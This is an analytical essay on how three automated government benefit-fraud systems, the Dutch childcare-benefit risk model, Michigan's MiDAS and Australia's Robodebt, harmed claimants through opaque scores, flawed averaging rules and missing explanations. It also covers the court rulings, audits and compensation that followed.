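The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated the model and published its findings in July 2020 in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect claims, then produced a scorecard that gave points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and childcare. Each month it scored every claim from 0 to 1. Staff received the 100 highest-scoring claims and, in principle, checked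 every claim above 0.8.

Staff could review the claim, contact the parent, withhold payment and ask for evidence, but they could not see which indicators had produced the score. Suppose most of a claim's points came from the childcare centre being 45 kilometres from the family's home. An employee who knew this could have asked about the distance, and the parent could have replied that she worked next door to the centre. Without this information, the employee could only ask for documents in general.

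One mother, Leigh-Anne Jansen, described such a check to the journalist Eychenne for *In the Netherlands, a Discriminatory Algorithm has Impoverished Thousands of Families*. In 2014 she sent proof that the benefit had paid for childcare, and the office asked for more documents without telling her which ones. Then the payments stopped and the office demanded €7,000, €9,000 and €5,000 for different years. She could not have known whether a risk score had prompted the check. According to EDRi's *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines*, parents who asked what they had done wrong got no answer, partly because the officials did not know either.

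Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) calls the model a "black box", and for staff and parents it was one. But the office had the scorecards, and gave the data protection authority eight of them, dated from March 2016 to April 2019. It could have shown reviewers the indicators that added most to each score, as US courts can show the points behind a pretrial risk score, so the model's complexity does not explain why reviewers lacked this information. For claims scored before March 2016, even an investigator could not fully reconstruct the reasons, because the office had not documented the model's earlier training.

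### Nationality as an indicator

One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. In the May 2018 scorecard, one value of this indicator added 8 points and the other subtracted 1. The office's director told investigators that not being Dutch raised the risk score, so the 8 points presumably went to applicants without Dutch nationality. Missing and unknown values also added 8 points. Nationality alone could not produce a high score, and the model ignored any second nationality a Dutch applicant had.

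The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Nationality matters for the benefit because applicants who are not Dutch must live in the country lawfully. But the indicator treated a German parent registered with a Dutch municipality, who met that condition, the same as someone with no right to stay. An indicator that combined nationality with registration or a residence permit would have been more accurate and less intrusive.

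If the screen had shown "not Dutch: +8", a reviewer could have checked the residence permit and disregarded those points, and a parent who saw it could have complained of discrimination years before the regulator's report. But some reviewers might have treated nationality as a reason for suspicion. The office removed the indicator in October 2018 only because it no longer helped to predict errors. Even after the removal, a list of indicators could not have ruled out discrimination. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that an apparently neutral feature, such as a postcode, can act as a proxy for nationality. To detect that, someone has to compare how often the model wrongly flags different groups.

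Amnesty also describes a loop in which the model learned from its own results and kept flagging people without Dutch nationality more often. Suppose two groups of parents each submit 1,000 claims, of which 100 are incorrect. Staff check 300 claims from one group and 100 from the other, and find 30 and 10 errors. If the software counts every unchecked claim as correct, it estimates error rates of 3% and 1%, although the true rate is 10% in both groups. If it learns only from checked claims, it estimates 10% for both. The loop therefore depends on how the office labelled unchecked claims. The nationality indicator had lost its predictive value by 2018, which suggests that the loop did not keep growing stronger for nationality itself.

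### A false answer to the regulator

In July 2017 the tax authority wrote to the data protection authority that it held no data on second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of the benefits office admitted that this answer was incorrect or incomplete. Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* reports that the data protection authority's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, later complained that the tax authority had misled investigators several times.

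A parent who received the 2017 answer could not have disproved it. The regulator could, because its investigators visited the office, questioned staff and copied the scorecards. In a separate hunt for organised fraud, staff had searched for unusual numbers of claims by nationality. Even the investigators could not establish everything about this, because an employee had since deleted the searches and their results.

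Dutch judges dealt with secrecy more directly in a case about SyRI, a system that combined data from several public bodies to flag people for possible benefit, tax or labour-law fraud. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The government had not disclosed the model or its indicators, so the court could not check whether the system discriminated, and the law did not require anyone to tell people that it had flagged them. The campaign groups that sued won without having to prove a mistake in any individual case, which would have been nearly impossible for people who didn't know they had been flagged.

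### A rule that no explanation of the score could fix

In 2020, a Dutch parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials about the childcare scandal. Its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it criticised parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority.

Much of the harm came from an all-or-nothing reading of the law. Suppose a parent's childcare cost €10,000, of which the benefit covered €8,000. If she could document paying only €1,500 of the remaining €2,000, the office could reclaim the entire €8,000. A perfect explanation of her risk score would have helped a reviewer find the missing €500 sooner, but the reviewer would still have demanded the full €8,000. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading for years and abandoned it only in October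 2019.

An explanation to the reviewer when a case was selected could therefore have shortened checks and spared some parents a suspension of payments, but the repayment rule would still have been disproportionate.

### From a pay record to a fraud finding in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. Until August 2015, MiDAS could flag a case as suspicious, determine that the claimant had committed fraud and impose a penalty without an employee reading the file.

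Judge Alice Batchelder explains the process with an example in her partial dissent to the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a federal appeal ruling. Mary Doe receives unemployment benefits in January and earns $1,300 in a new job in March. MiDAS divides the $1,300 by the 13 weeks of the quarter and treats her as having earned $100 in every week, including the weeks in January when she had no job, so her benefits look improper. This happened to a real claimant, Suzette Heathcote. Other cases began when a former employer objected to a claim.

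MiDAS next sent a questionnaire that did not contain the word "fraud". It asked whether the claimant had intentionally provided false information, but the software ignored a "no". The result depended on her answer to a second question, about why she believed she was entitled to benefits.

| Answer chosen | What MiDAS did |
|---|---|
| Needed the money | Found fraud |
| Someone else filed the claim or reported for her | Found fraud |
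| Had not yet been paid when she reported | Found an overpayment by mistake |
| Reported net pay instead of gross | Found an overpayment by mistake |
| Did not understand how to report | Found an overpayment by mistake |
| Thought her employer reported her earnings | Found an overpayment by mistake |
| Other | Took the case out of the automatic process |
| No reply within ten days | Found fraud |

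Mary Doe could not choose "I was out of work and met the conditions". She could add a statement and payslips, but the software ignored them unless she had also chosen "Other". According to federal investigators, most of the automatic fraud findings were made because people did not reply.

The penalty was four times the benefits classified as fraudulent, plus interest of 1% a month. If MiDAS classified $400 of Doe's benefits as fraudulent after four years, she would owe $400 in repayment, $1,600 in penalties and $1,232 in interest, a total of $3,232. Such delays were realistic because the software searched up to six years of past claims.

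One sentence on the questionnaire could have exposed the error: "You earned $1,300 from January to March, so we counted $100 for each week, including the weeks when you received benefits." Doe would have known immediately that this was wrong. Better still, an agency employee could have checked the calculation before the questionnaire went out and asked the employer for Doe's start date, which would not have required a reply from Doe.

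Even a clear letter would not have reached many claimants, because MiDAS sent letters to old addresses, and thousands came back. State auditors found that staff had left more than 90% of calls to the number on the notices unanswered. An explanation also could not have supplied the missing evidence of intent. "We found fraud because you did not reply" would have accurately described what the software did, but failing to answer a letter does not prove that someone lied.

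### What happened when a claimant objected

Grant Bauserman did receive his notices and object in time. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes his case but does not identify the data that raised suspicion. He had collected benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. On 3 December 2014 the agency sent him one notice that he had been ineligible and another that he had intentionally misled it or concealed information. It demanded $19,910, including penalties and interest.

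He protested through the agency's website. The agency forwarded his protest to the state's hearing office, which sent it back. In June 2015 the agency seized his tax refund. It did not review the information he had submitted until after the seizure, when it concluded that he had been eligible and had hidden nothing. It declared its findings void on 30 September 2015, almost ten months after the notices, and returned the money. A clearer notice would not have ensured that somebody read Bauserman's reply before the agency took his refund, which is what he needed.

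Other claimants took their appeals to a hearing. According to Batchelder, they arrived without knowing what they were accused of, because neither MiDAS nor paper copies of its material were available. The agency later began sending its reasons privately to the judges who heard the appeals, but not to the claimants, who could have corrected them. It removed some judges who expressed concern about this practice.

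### How many of Michigan's findings were wrong

The Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) attributes the often-cited 93% error rate for MiDAS to a state audit of 22,000 fraud findings. But in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a trial judge in the Eastern District of Michigan examined the evidence and noted that the state had never produced such an audit and that the claimants' lawyers had relied on news articles.

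The agency's own review, completed in 2017, reversed about 85% of 40,195 fraud findings that the software had made alone and 44% of 22,589 in which staff had taken some part. In total, it reversed about 44,000 of 62,784 findings, or 70%. The rate may be lower for the second group because staff caught errors or because they handled different kinds of cases. Some people cleared of fraud had still received too much by mistake, so a reversal doesn't always mean that the person owed nothing.

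There is no reliable count because of how the agency ran MiDAS. If it had rechecked a few hundred random findings in the first month, it would have known that most were wrong before it sent tens of thousands more.

### What officials knew

Some officials understood the software well enough to object. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the policy group, testified that he had repeatedly recommended against the decision trees that turned answers into fraud findings, but the agency did not act on his advice. Its director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015 after employees reported that MiDAS was treating matters such as late filing as fraud. That November, the US Department of Labor found that the agency's forms did not clearly state the reasons for its suspicion.

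The courts disagreed about when an explanation comes too late. The Eastern District of Michigan found that the final notices described the alleged overpayments adequately but arrived after the agency had found fraud and demanded repayment. In 2023 a majority of the Sixth Circuit noted that the four remaining claimants lost money only months or years after the notices and could have appealed in between. It gave Geskey and Moffett-Massey immunity because no earlier case had clearly established that such a procedure was unlawful, and it did not decide whether the forms were constitutional. The trial court's view of timing makes more sense for someone trying to correct a wrong date of employment, because a finding of fraud starts a 30-day deadline that she may not know about.

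### Robodebt, a calculation anyone could follow

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used almost the same averaging rule as MiDAS. It compared the income benefit recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. When people did not provide other evidence, it divided the annual figure evenly across the period they had worked, often the whole year.

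Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then spends the next 13 out of work on a benefit of A$600 a fortnight. She earned A$26,000 over the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the averaged figure makes her appear entitled to only A$150 a fortnight. She therefore appears to owe A$450 × 13 = A$5,850, although she reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

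No one needed an explanation method to understand this. But the early letters asked people to confirm their annual income without making clear what the agency would do with it. A woman who truthfully confirmed A$26,000 could create the false debt by doing so. The scheme also made recipients find payslips from years earlier, whereas staff had often contacted employers themselves before. A letter that included the calculation would have shown her which payslips mattered, but it would not have helped her get them if the employer had closed.

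The government kept using Robodebt's income averaging until November 2019, even though newspapers and the Commonwealth Ombudsman had explained the method in 2017. It stopped when a court challenge by one recipient, Deanna Amato, was about to succeed. Explaining the demands better would not have made them lawful, because averaged income was not enough evidence of a debt. Government lawyers had warned about this in 2014. In its July 2023 report, the royal commission into the scheme called it "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal".

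Explaining the rule could have helped most before the scheme began, if ministers had received both the worked example and the legal advice. By 2017, recipients needed a court ruling or a minister willing to stop the scheme.

### What inquiries into failures leave out

Investigators usually examine a system after it has gone badly wrong, which makes it hard to tell how much a missing explanation contributed. In a hypothetical group of 50 benefit systems, 40 give no reasons for their flags and ten do. If four of the 40 fail and one of the ten fails, the failure rate is 10% in both groups. But investigators who examined the five failures would find that four of the systems gave no reasons, and readers might conclude that the lack of reasons had caused the harm.

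None of the three countries ran the same system with and without explanations, and in each, several faults occurred together. Michigan had vague forms, a bad averaging rule, unanswered phones and extreme penalties, so nobody can measure from the court records how many findings a better form would have prevented. Courts must also answer the legal question before them, so the Sixth Circuit's grant of immunity, for example, is not evidence that the questionnaires were clear.

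Inquiries are much better at establishing what people could see at a given moment. The Dutch scorecards and the Michigan questionnaire are stronger evidence of this than an official's later recollection, and no laboratory experiment could have uncovered them. These documents show that particular people lacked information they needed, but not how often that information would have changed the result.

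### Compensation and reform

The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights, and that October the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle the *Bauserman* case. Michigan law now forbids basing a fraud finding solely on a computer-identified discrepancy in reported wages. An employee must examine the facts and independently decide that the violation was intentional. This corrects the main flaw in the old procedure, provided that staff have time to do more than approve the software's findings.

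Australia cancelled or refunded about A$1.7 billion in debts claimed from more than 400,000 people, and paid A$112 million in a 2021 class-action settlement. In 2023 the government accepted the royal commission's recommendations, fully or in principle. These included a clear legal framework for automated decisions, with plain-language explanations of how they work. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, subject to court approval.

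The Dutch government resigned over the childcare scandal in January 2021 and offered affected parents at least €30,000 each. By 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, many of whom were still waiting for a full assessment of their losses. Nextens reported that the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for privacy violations.

The Netherlands is still investigating its older risk models. In 2025 the finance ministry published a report by the consultancy KPMG on the tax authority's Risk Analysis Model (RAM), and conceded that using RAM had broken the privacy, security and archiving rules of the time. The data protection authority's letter *Onderzoek naar RAM en de ‘met RAM vergelijkbare systemen’* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) also covers similar systems.
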